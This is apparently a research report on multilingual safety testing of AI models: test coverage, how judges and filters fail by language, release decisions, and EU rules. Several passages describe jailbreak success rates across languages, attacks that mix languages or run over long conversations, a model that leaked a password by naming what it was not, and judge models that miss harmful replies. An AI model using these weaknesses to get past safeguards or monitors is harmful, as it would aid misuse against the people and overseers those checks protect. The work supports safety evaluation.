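The count of seven Hausa slices also overstates how well the language was tested. Four of them are collections of labelled social media posts, which are useful for training a filter but aren't requests to an assistant. One of those four is the missing NaijaOffens. The other three are *UbuntuGuard*, TukaBench and a set of 14 prompts by a single author. TukaBench's public release had 300 of its 986 Hausa items at the time of the audit, which a reader would notice only by opening the files and counting.

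Reported agreement between graders can be low even in careful work. Local fact-checkers sorted hostile posts in a Kenyan collection into derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous ones, and their agreement was 0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Onuoha and colleagues blame the categories rather than the fact-checkers, since people who know a place well should be able to agree on a distinction that makes sense there. Some teams use only one grader per item to limit how much abuse people have to read, which is a good reason but leaves the labels unchecked.

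In the audit, one person rated each slice, nobody measured whether a second person would have agreed, and the search may have missed datasets. The audit covers only published data, so a developer may have better Hausa tests in private. In the study by Marx and Dunaiski that the audit relies on, long conversations defeated safeguards about as well in English, which has plenty of data, as in African languages. This weakens the audit's suggestion that limited data may help explain why such conversations still work in African languages.

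### A government test in ten languages

Government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom ran a joint test, led by Singapore, and published the results in January 2026. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how they tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts in five categories: privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime, and jailbreaking (attempts to override a model's instructions).

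A list of languages and categories can hide gaps in testing. Even this careful project, which covered ten languages and five categories, did not test every category in every language. The full English set had 699 prompts. The Cantonese set had about 150, only on privacy and intellectual property, and the Farsi set had 248, with none on violent crime or jailbreaking.

Human graders found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages scored slightly below English, and jailbreaking was the weakest category. In Japanese, 63.7% of attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded, compared with 26.3% in English. In privacy, however, English scored below the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

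A third model also judged every response. This is how often its verdicts differed from those of the human graders:

| Language | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

The order does not follow how much text each language has, since Japanese has far more than Kiswahili. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because some slices left out jailbreaking, which caused the most disagreement in every non-English language where the teams tested it. The figures also seem to combine two kinds of error, because the judge had to decide both whether each response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. In French, the judge agreed with the humans on acceptability 97% of the time, so most of the 8.3% probably concerns refusals.

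The judge's most common serious mistake was passing responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. It also missed Farsi refusals unless they came at the start, although Farsi speakers often consider it more polite to explain before declining. One model, told to keep the password "Delta012" secret, replied in French that it could not reveal the password but that it was not "Delta012", and the judge counted the secret as safe.

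Such errors matter because many researchers rely entirely on automated grading. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 multilingual studies. Of the 42 classified by grading method, 26 used only automated grading and four used only humans. Human verdicts are also imperfect. In the joint test, four Korean reviewers sometimes disagreed sharply, and one reviewer could change their mind on a second reading.

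Vij and colleagues mostly ran each test once, with few graders per language, on models that are now old. Their failure rates are therefore weak evidence of how often GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would fail. The lessons about judging are more likely to still apply, although a newer judge might make fewer of these mistakes.

### Translated, adapted and native-written tests

How people write a test limits what it can find. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 for safety and ten for general ability. Native speakers wrote eight from scratch, two were pure translations, two were synthetic, and the other 25 mixed these methods. Only seven of the safety benchmarks focused on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten general ones.

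One of the benchmarks in the review, Microsoft's RTP-LX, paid professionals between $19 and $54 an hour to adapt prompts. Assume that a writer can adapt ten prompts an hour or invent four, and that machine translation costs a cent per prompt. A set of 300 prompts then costs:

| Kind of test | Cost of 300 prompts | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Translated by machine | $3 | Local harms, slang, and any meaning lost in translation |
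| Adapted by a native speaker | $570 to $1,620 | Harms that nobody thought of in the original language |
| Written from scratch | $1,425 to $4,050 | Harms the writers have not met, and exact comparison with English |

These prices don't include finding the writers and checking their work, which can be the larger task. AfriHate, a collection of hate speech in 15 African languages, needed more than 20 institutions.

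Translation errors can change the result of a test. In the joint test, the Malay translation of a request to forge someone's handwriting used a word that means "copy", which made the request sound more innocent. When ChatGPT was used to translate text for a Chinese benchmark, it refused to translate some unsafe text and toned down other passages. Mustafa and Wu describe a project that cut translation errors from 71% to 12% in Bengali, and from 36% to 3% in Malay, by adding a rewriting step and human correction. Even a corrected translation leaves out local harms that the original test didn't cover. Researchers in Indonesia identified seven categories of local harm missing from two widely used lists, including regional separatism and misreadings of the national philosophy.

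Tests written directly in a language, rather than translated, can also fail to represent how all its speakers use it. About two thirds of the people who wrote one Arabic benchmark came from Egypt. Writers may also stick to the standard language, and 18 of the 27 safety benchmarks made no allowance for dialects or mixed languages.

A developer should combine adapted prompts with prompts written by native speakers. Adapting the same core set for every language allows comparison with English, and a smaller native-written set can reveal harms that the core set doesn't cover. In each of its 15 full-coverage languages, the invented assistant's developer could use 200 adapted prompts and 100 native-written ones, and report a separate failure rate for each set.

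Mustafa and Wu scored the benchmarks on nine qualities, such as native data and local harm categories. The second author rescored 12 of the benchmarks without seeing the first author's scores, and their scores matched exactly only 51% of the time, so small differences in score between benchmarks mean little. Mustafa also mentored the team that audited the Hausa, Swahili and French slices, so the two studies are not fully independent.

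### When a model is safe by accident

A model that misunderstands a harmful request will often give a harmless reply. In the joint test, one prompt asked a model to decode a hidden question about the moon landing, a topic it had been instructed not to discuss. The model passed because it decoded the prompt as a question about the largest country in the world. Many Telugu responses also counted as harmless because they were unrelated to the request. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, so its Telugu score is weak evidence of what it writes in Telugu.

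Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026), in *RedVox*, measured the effect in eight models that accept speech. They recorded volunteers in five European languages and gave "safe by accident" its own label. The results for the four models with the fewest unsafe responses were:

| Model | Unsafe | Borderline | Safe by accident | Safe with understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-realtime-2 | 1.1% | 3.2% | 9.9% | 85.8% |
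| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.6% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.1% | 13.2% | 0.3% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 3.4% | 7.5% | 1.3% | 87.8% |

GPT-realtime-2 had the fewest unsafe responses, but Qwen3-Omni, an open model, most often understood the request and handled it safely.

The problem can be much larger in small text models. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave models harmful requests along with a web page that would help fulfil them. They told four small models to answer in Chinese or Hindi. Of the responses that were not harmful, only 40.0% were genuine refusals, while 51.5% cited language difficulties or were unusable.

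Counting only harmful responses can make the more dangerous language look safer. When the request was in English, Llama 3.2 3B opened the page 64.2% of the time, and 40.0% of its responses after doing so were harmful. In Swahili it opened the page 98.0% of the time, but only 10.8% of its responses after doing so were harmful. It was much more likely to start a harmful task in Swahili but much worse at finishing it. In four commercial models, which understood more, the share of harmful responses after opening the page rose from 46.5% in English to 60.7% in the lower-resource languages.

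The remedy is to grade safety and understanding separately. The grading scheme in *AfriGuard* (2026) gives no safety credit to a response that is harmless only because it is incoherent or irrelevant. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, uses separate instructions for judging safety, helpfulness and writing quality.

Suppose a model answers 100 harmful requests in Twi with 5 harmful responses, 45 refusals and 50 nonsensical responses. The failure rate is 5% of all responses but 10% of those that show the model understood the request, and the developer should publish both. The developer can also test understanding directly by asking the model to restate each request in English, and by sending a harmless request of similar difficulty. If the model cannot explain in Twi how to store rice, its failure to explain how to make a poison is not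 evidence of good safeguards.

### Separating the model from its filters

Testing only the finished product cannot show whether the model or its filter failed. Suppose the model responds harmfully to 10% of the test requests in both English and Tamil. If the filter catches 90% of those responses in English and 20% in Tamil, harm reaches the user in 1% of English cases and 8% of Tamil ones. The Tamil figure would also be 8% if the model responded harmfully to 40% of requests and the filter caught 80% of those responses, but the product would then need a safer model rather than a better filter.

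A filter's performance can vary widely between languages. Mustafa and Wu report that WildGuard, an open filter, had an F1 score of 78.89 in Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, but only 2.32 in Tamil, which is also spoken there. Filters can also block too much. One type, which blocks text that looks statistically unusual, stopped 87.1% of harmless Bengali questions. A product with that filter might still do very well on a test made up only of harmful requests.

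The developer can find the cause in four steps:

1. Run the prompts through the model with the filter off, and have people grade the responses.
2. Give the filter those same responses and count how many harmful ones it catches and how many harmless ones it blocks.
3. Translate the harmful responses that it missed into English and try again. If the filter now catches them, language is probably the problem.
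4. Test the finished product, in case the parts behave differently together.

An outsider usually can't turn the filter off and has to ask the developer for the results of the first two steps. The model judge also needs to be checked separately. If the judge and the filter were both trained mainly on English, they may miss the same harmful responses, and the product will look safe when it isn't.

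### A checklist for one language slice

These questions apply to any language on a coverage list. The last column gives example answers for Hausa that should worry a reader.

| Question | Good evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| How many prompts are there? | A count of the actual files | Only a total for all languages |
| Who wrote them, and in what language? | Named methods, with the share that native speakers wrote | "Expert-written", when the experts wrote in English |
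| Who checked the translation? | Two native speakers and an error rate | One person read 20 items |
| Which harms and uses do they cover? | A count for each | Nothing on self-harm for a counselling service |
| Which forms of the language? | Slang, mixed sentences and the scripts people use | No Ajami, the Arabic-based script for Hausa |
| Is the material new? | A list of earlier sources | The same tweets under a new name |
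| Did the model understand? | The share of responses that are on topic and in Hausa | Nonsense counted as safe |
| How reliable are the human graders? | Their agreement in Hausa | An average over all languages |
| How reliable is the judge? | Its missed harms and false alarms in Hausa | A single agreement rate |
| Does the product refuse too much? | Results for harmless Hausa requests | Harmful requests only |
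| Which part failed? | Results with the filter on and off | Results for the finished product only |
| When was the test? | The date and exact model version | Results from an earlier model |

A language's test data can still be useful if it fails one of these checks. Reused tweets, for example, can still reveal a failure. But if the data doesn't cover a harm, it can't support any claim about that harm, and a low failure rate is hard to believe when nobody has tested the judge.

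### Correcting for harm that the judge misses

The Japanese results show how much a judge's errors can matter. For one set of 400 prompts per model, Japan's team published both the judge's verdicts and the human ones:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful according to the judge | 41 (10.3%) | 11 (2.8%) |
| Harmful according to humans | 81 (20.3%) | 30 (7.5%) |
| Share of harmful responses the judge caught | 50.6% | 36.7% |
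| False alarms | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement on whether responses were harmful | 90% | 95% |

The judge agreed with the human graders on 95% of Model 2's responses but missed almost two thirds of the harmful ones. A judge that passed everything would have agreed 92.5% of the time, because most responses were harmless. The graders could also see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them less willing to overrule it, so the judge may have missed even more harmful responses.

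A developer can correct a later result if it knows the judge's catch rate (the share of harmful responses it flags) and its false alarm rate (the share of harmless ones it flags):

true failure rate = (judge's failure rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose the developer runs 1,000 new Japanese prompts on Model 1 and the judge flags 60, or 6%. With a catch rate of 50.6% and no false alarms, the corrected rate is 6% ÷ 0.506, or 11.9%. If the developer had decided to withhold the model at any rate above 10%, the correction would change its decision.

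The corrected figure is itself uncertain. The catch rate comes from only 81 harmful responses and could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 61%, which puts the true failure rate between about 10% and 15%, before allowing for chance in the new sample. False alarms matter too:

| False alarm rate | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 10.1% |
| 2% | 8.2% |
| 4% | 4.3% |

The developer also can't safely reuse one model's catch rate for another. Applying Model 1's rate to Model 2 would give a failure rate of 5.4%, but humans found 7.5%. The rates differed even though both models answered the same prompts in the same language, so a catch rate measured in English would be even less reliable for Hausa.

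It is often safer to have people grade every response the judge flags and a random sample of those it passes. For Model 1, the judge passed 359 responses. If a Japanese speaker read 100 of them and found 11 harmful, the developer would estimate about 39 harmful ones among all 359. Adding the 41 harmful responses the judge flagged gives 80 out of 400 (20%), close to the true count of 81. The uncertainty range would be wide, roughly 16% to 27%, but the developer would know that the judge's figure of 10% was far too low.

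A clean result is also weaker evidence when the judge misses harmful responses. The 299 clean tests rule out failure rates above 1% only if the judge catches every harmful response. If it catches half, they rule out only rates above 2%, and the developer would need about 600 clean tests to rule out rates above 1%.

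## Deciding what to release where, and reporting the gaps

Most contexts will still be untested after testing. If the developer of the invented assistant needs 400 graded responses to judge one context properly, its 10,000 tests cover 25 of its 3,060 contexts. The developer still has to decide what people in the other 3,035 can do with the product.

### The options for a partly tested model

The developer has six main options and can combine them:

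| Option | Main argument for it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Release everywhere | Everyone gets a useful tool at once | Users discover the failures that the tests missed |
| Delay everywhere | Gives time to fix problems that affect all languages | People in well-tested contexts have to wait too |
| Release in stages, by country or language | Early problems reach fewer people | The worst-served countries usually come last |
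| Limit certain uses, such as advice on doses | Keeps the low-risk uses available | The product has to recognise the risky questions in every language |
| Add filters | Often quicker than retraining the model | Filters may be weakest in the same languages as the model |
| List supported languages and warn about the rest | Cheap, and candid about the gaps | Few users read the list, and they can still use other languages |

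For ordinary use, the developer can decide separately what to release in each context. It can't do this for deliberate misuse, because attackers can also use the product in languages and from countries where the developer doesn't offer it. The developer therefore has to fix the model or its filter before releasing the model to anyone, or restrict the dangerous abilities to vetted users.

Staged release works best where the developer can learn quickly from a small group. Suppose it first offers Hausa health advice to a tenth of its Hausa users, and they have 2,000 such conversations a month. At a failure rate of 5%, there would be 100 failures a month, instead of 1,000 if all Hausa users had access. Reviewers who read 400 of the 2,000 conversations would learn about as much as from a test of the same size, and the questions would be ones that people really asked. But the first users bear the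 risk, so the developer should tell them that the service is on trial and get their consent before anyone reads their messages. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the EU's voluntary code for AI developers, lists gradually widening access as an example of a safety measure.

### What withholding a tool costs

Blocking a product also hurts people, but incident reports don't record this harm. For example, if a developer blocks its chatbot from answering health questions in Hausa, a mother in a village outside Kano might wait until morning to take her feverish baby to the hospital, when the chatbot could have told her to go that night.

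The ordinary-use score can help with the comparison. Suppose the model fails in 8% of the 20,000 Hausa health conversations each month, with the severity of 20 and the 0.8 chance of nothing else catching the failure from the earlier example:

20,000 × 8% × 20 × 0.8 = 25,600 units of harm

Now suppose some conversations give people help worth 10 units that they would not otherwise have had. If one conversation in ten does so, the benefit is 20,000 units and blocking is better, but if one in seven does, the benefit is about 28,600 units and releasing is better. The developer is unlikely to know which rate is closer to the truth, though its partners in Kano could tell it what patients do when they can't ask a chatbot. Blocking helps if they call a nurse, but makes things worse if they turn to a rival assistant that fails more often.

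A company may also reasonably hold itself more responsible for a wrong dose its product gives than for good advice it doesn't give. That supports a stricter limit than the sum alone would, but not blocking everything. The assistant could explain which symptoms need a doctor and decline to calculate doses, which would keep much of the benefit and remove some of the worst failures.

### Supported-language lists

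When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, it listed eight supported languages: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. Meta had also trained the model on text in other languages, which it allowed developers to use if they took responsibility for doing so safely. Meta added Arabic, Indonesian, Tagalog and Vietnamese to the list for Llama 4, released in April 2025. Neither list includes Amharic, Hausa, Swahili or Yoruba.

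A hospital in Addis Ababa that read the first list would have known that Meta did not vouch for Amharic. The warning was justified, since Aziz and colleagues found that the smallest Llama 3.1 model rarely refused harmful requests in Amharic. But a model can still respond in languages that its list leaves out.

Calling a language "supported" can mean that the menus are in that language, that the model writes it well, or that someone has tested the model's safety in it. A developer should say which it means, and for which uses. Users also need warnings about gaps in testing or support to appear in their own language when they ask about something affected, because a Lao speaker asking about a medicine is unlikely to have read a model card in English.

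Developers can go further and block a language or country, but people get round such limits easily. A program that detects languages may classify a message that mixes Hausa and English as English. Users can paste their question into a translator, and people in a blocked country can connect through another country. Blocking a subject is also unreliable if the filter can't recognise it in the user's language. WildGuard, for example, was almost useless in Tamil.

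These limits still reduce risk in ordinary use, because most people who ask about a fever are not trying to get around a block. But some will switch to English, and those who read it poorly may misunderstand the dose even when it is correct.

### A decision rule fixed in advance

A developer that sees the results first will be tempted to choose a limit that its product meets. So before testing begins, it should write down the limit, the number of tests and the consequences, and name the person who can approve an exception. In the EU code, Samwald and colleagues also ask companies to define in advance which risks they will accept and to add a safety margin for errors in their tests.

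Suppose the developer will offer health advice only where the failure rate is below 3%, and tests it with 400 independent prompts per context:

| Failures in 400 tests | What the developer can conclude | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | The rate is below 3%, with 95% confidence | Releases health advice |
| 7 to 18 | The rate could be above or below 3% | Releases general health information without doses, and tests 400 new prompts |
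| 19 or more | The rate is above 3%, with 95% confidence | Withholds health advice until a corrected version passes a new test |

If a context has had fewer than 400 tests, the developer compares 3% with the range of plausible rates. Here are three invented results, where each end of the range is a one-sided 95% limit:

| | Portuguese, Brazil | Hausa, Nigeria | Lao, Laos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 400 | 400 | 60 |
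| Failures | 4 | 32 | 0 |
| Observed failure rate | 1% | 8% | 0% |
| Plausible range | 0.3% to 2.3% | 5.9% to 10.6% | 0% to 4.9% |
| Result | Clear pass | Clear failure | Too few tests to tell |

Lao has the best observed rate but does not pass, because a language with a true failure rate of 3% would get through 60 tests without a failure 16% of the time. The developer therefore leaves out doses in Lao and runs the full 400 tests.

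The rule is strict enough that a language can fail even when its true rate is below the limit. A language with a true rate of 1% has an 89% chance of passing the first test, but one with a rate of 2% has only a 31% chance. Allowing a retest helps such languages, but for a language whose true rate is exactly 3%, it also raises the chance of wrongly passing from about 4% to about 8%. The plan should therefore allow only one retest.

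If the developer has reserved 2,600 tests for a second round, it can retest six languages this way. Most contexts will have no test results, so the rule also needs a default for them. The developer could allow help with schoolwork and letter-writing in every language it offers, but withhold advice on doses wherever it has no evidence.

Conversations about self-harm need a different default, because a bare refusal could hurt someone in distress. The assistant could show a short message that a native speaker wrote and a local organisation checked, with contacts that work in the user's country. The developer would still have to test whether the assistant detects distress in each language.

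### How use after release should change the next tests

User reports are useful for finding new kinds of failure, but they are a poor way to compare languages. Suppose American users report 2% of the failures they meet in English, while Hausa speakers report 0.2% because the form is in English:

| | English, United States | Hausa, Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Health conversations a month | 2,400,000 | 20,000 |
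| Failure rate | 0.5% | 5% |
| Failures | 12,000 | 1,000 |
| Reports | 240 | 2 |
| Reports per 10,000 conversations | 1 | 1 |

The two services look equally safe, although one fails ten times as often. To avoid this mistake, the developer should also have people grade, in each language, a random sample of conversations from users who have agreed to this. Samwald and colleagues suggest other sources of information, including anonymous reporting channels, regular talks with affected groups, and public forums and social media.

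Each kind of evidence should lead to a particular change:

| What the developer learns | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Two Hausa users report a wrong dose of a malaria medicine for a child | Adds new prompts about children's doses in Hausa and in other languages of the region |
| A random sample shows a higher failure rate than expected | Replaces the expected rate in the context's risk score |
| People use the product in a language or country missing from the list | Adds the context to the sampling frame |
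| Someone gets help with a cyberattack by mixing two languages | Adds the method to the misuse tests and tries it in many languages |
| A user suffers serious harm | Tests within days and reconsiders the release |

The developer should keep prompts that come from incidents separate from its random sample. If it mixes them, the failure rate will rise simply because staff added difficult cases, and the developer won't be able to compare one model version with the next. It also has to reword an incident prompt after a fix, since the model may have learned to handle only the original wording.

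Even good prompts become less useful over time. The Frontier Model Forum warns that if an English test has leaked into training data, its translations may be compromised too. It recommends replacing test material on a regular schedule and keeping some test sets private.

### What the rules require

Three sets of rules address parts of this problem, but none lists the languages to test or sets a maximum failure rate.

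| | Whom it covers | Legal force | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large | Binding | Companies must consider "regional or linguistic aspects" of risk |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Companies that sign it and offer the most advanced models | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with a binding law | Not mentioned |
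| New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | Companies that signed them | Voluntary | Under-represented languages as a group |

The Digital Services Act, in the text on the Council of the European Union's website, applies its strictest duties to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their providers must assess systemic risks every year, and also before adding a feature that is likely to have a critical effect on those risks. In each assessment, they must consider regional and linguistic aspects, including those specific to one member state. They must then take reasonable and effective measures against the risks they find. After an independent audit, they must publish the results, though they may remove confidential material.

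ChatGPT came under these duties on August 31, 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, which leaves two gaps:

- Very large platforms must report their moderation staff, and the accuracy of their automated moderation, for each official EU language. The law doesn't extend this requirement to search engines.
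- The duties may not cover every conversation. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that ChatGPT's 159.1 million EU search users are only part of its audience. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", which OpenAI would then have to assess, but the question is still open. A Hungarian teenager who talks to ChatGPT about self-harm without triggering a web search might therefore fall outside the assessment.

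The law covers risks in the EU, so it doesn't cover health advice in Kano. But Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that it will let approved outside researchers request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks, and these researchers could ask for results by language.

**The Code of Practice.** The EU's AI Act sets binding duties for developers of general-purpose models, and the code offers one way to meet them. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 companies that have signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act. The Commission can enforce the duties from August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

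The safety chapter concerns systemic risks to the EU and requires signatories to examine four in particular: loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a risk is unacceptable, the company has to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. It also has to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, within ten days of learning that its model was involved in a death and within fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health.

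The chapter requires testers to try at least as hard as the relevant attackers would to draw out dangerous abilities, though it does not mention languages. Attackers can use a translator, so testing for weapons risks only in English would be hard to defend. But a company could follow the reporting rules without revealing such a gap. Companies have to include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and five samples from a test in 51 languages would show at most five of those languages.

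Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and four Indian companies, including Sarvam, signed the New Delhi commitments in February 2026, according to TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. One pledge concerns data on how people use AI. In the other, the companies promise to improve how they evaluate AI systems across languages, cultures and local contexts.

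Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the multilingual pledge clear but nonbinding, and the first of its kind. The Asia Group, in *The Big Picture*, expects companies to report their progress through channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, a voluntary scheme that grew out of the G7. Since the published accounts mention no minimum number of languages or tests, a company could add one language and claim progress. Outsiders should therefore ask each signatory which languages it has added since February 2026 and what it found in them.

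### A model coverage statement

A developer could answer such questions before anyone asks by publishing a coverage statement with each version. This invented extract covers single health questions in the finished app, with its filter on, in October 2026:

| Language and country | Tests | Origin of the prompts | Failures | Plausible failure rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, United States | 1,000 | Native speakers wrote all of them | 5 | 0.2% to 1.0% | Health advice available |
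| Portuguese, Brazil | 400 | 250 adapted, 150 native-written | 4 | 0.3% to 2.3% | Health advice available |
| Hausa, Nigeria | 400 | 250 adapted, 150 native-written | 32 (12 adapted, 20 native-written) | 5.9% to 10.6% | No health advice |
| Lao, Laos | 60 | Machine translations that one native speaker checked | 0 | 0% to 4.9% | No doses; full test by February 2027 |

The statement should list the known gaps next to the results:

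- No long conversations in Hausa or Lao
- No voice messages in any of the four languages
- No Hausa prompts in Ajami script, and only 15 that mix Hausa with English
- Only one grader in Lao, so no measure of agreement
- No results for the model without its filter

In the Hausa row, the model failed on 4.8% of the adapted prompts but 13.3% of the native-written ones, so testing with only adapted prompts would have made it look much safer.

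If the developer published one pooled rate instead, all of this would disappear. The four languages had 41 failures in 1,860 tests, or 2.2%, which is below the 3% limit even though Hausa clearly fails it. Weighting the results by traffic hides Hausa even better. Suppose Lao also has 20,000 health conversations a month:

| | Conversations a month | Observed failure rate | Failures a month |
|---|---|---|---|
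| English | 2,400,000 | 0.5% | 12,000 |
| Portuguese | 240,000 | 1% | 2,400 |
| Hausa | 20,000 | 8% | 1,600 |
| Lao | 20,000 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 2,680,000 | 0.60% | 16,000 |

A reader who knew only the total and the number of conversations could not rule out that all 16,000 failures were in Hausa, which would be a failure rate of 80%. In general, the highest rate that a pooled figure allows in one language is:

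highest possible rate = pooled rate ÷ the language's share of the total

If the answer is above 100%, the pooled rate rules out nothing for that language.

A pooled rate can also improve while one language gets worse. Suppose the next version lowers the English failure rate from 0.5% to 0.4% but doubles the Hausa rate to 16%. English would have 2,400 fewer failures and Hausa 1,600 more, so the pooled rate would fall from 0.60% to 0.57%, and the developer could truthfully report an overall improvement.

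The Forum advises developers to report results by language, by dialect or script where relevant, and by type of harm, and to say how much the graders disagreed. There is little reason to keep the results for ordinary use secret. A company may fear that publishing a figure of 8% for Hausa will make it look worse than a rival that publishes nothing, so buyers such as hospitals and governments should ask every supplier for the same table of results.

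Misuse results are harder to publish, because naming the language with the weakest safeguards shows attackers where to start. Secrecy gives limited protection, since anyone can screen a hundred languages cheaply, but a developer shouldn't do that work for attackers while the weakness remains. The developer can publish the number of languages it screened and the limit it set, give the full results to a national AI safety institute, and name the language once it has fixed the problem.
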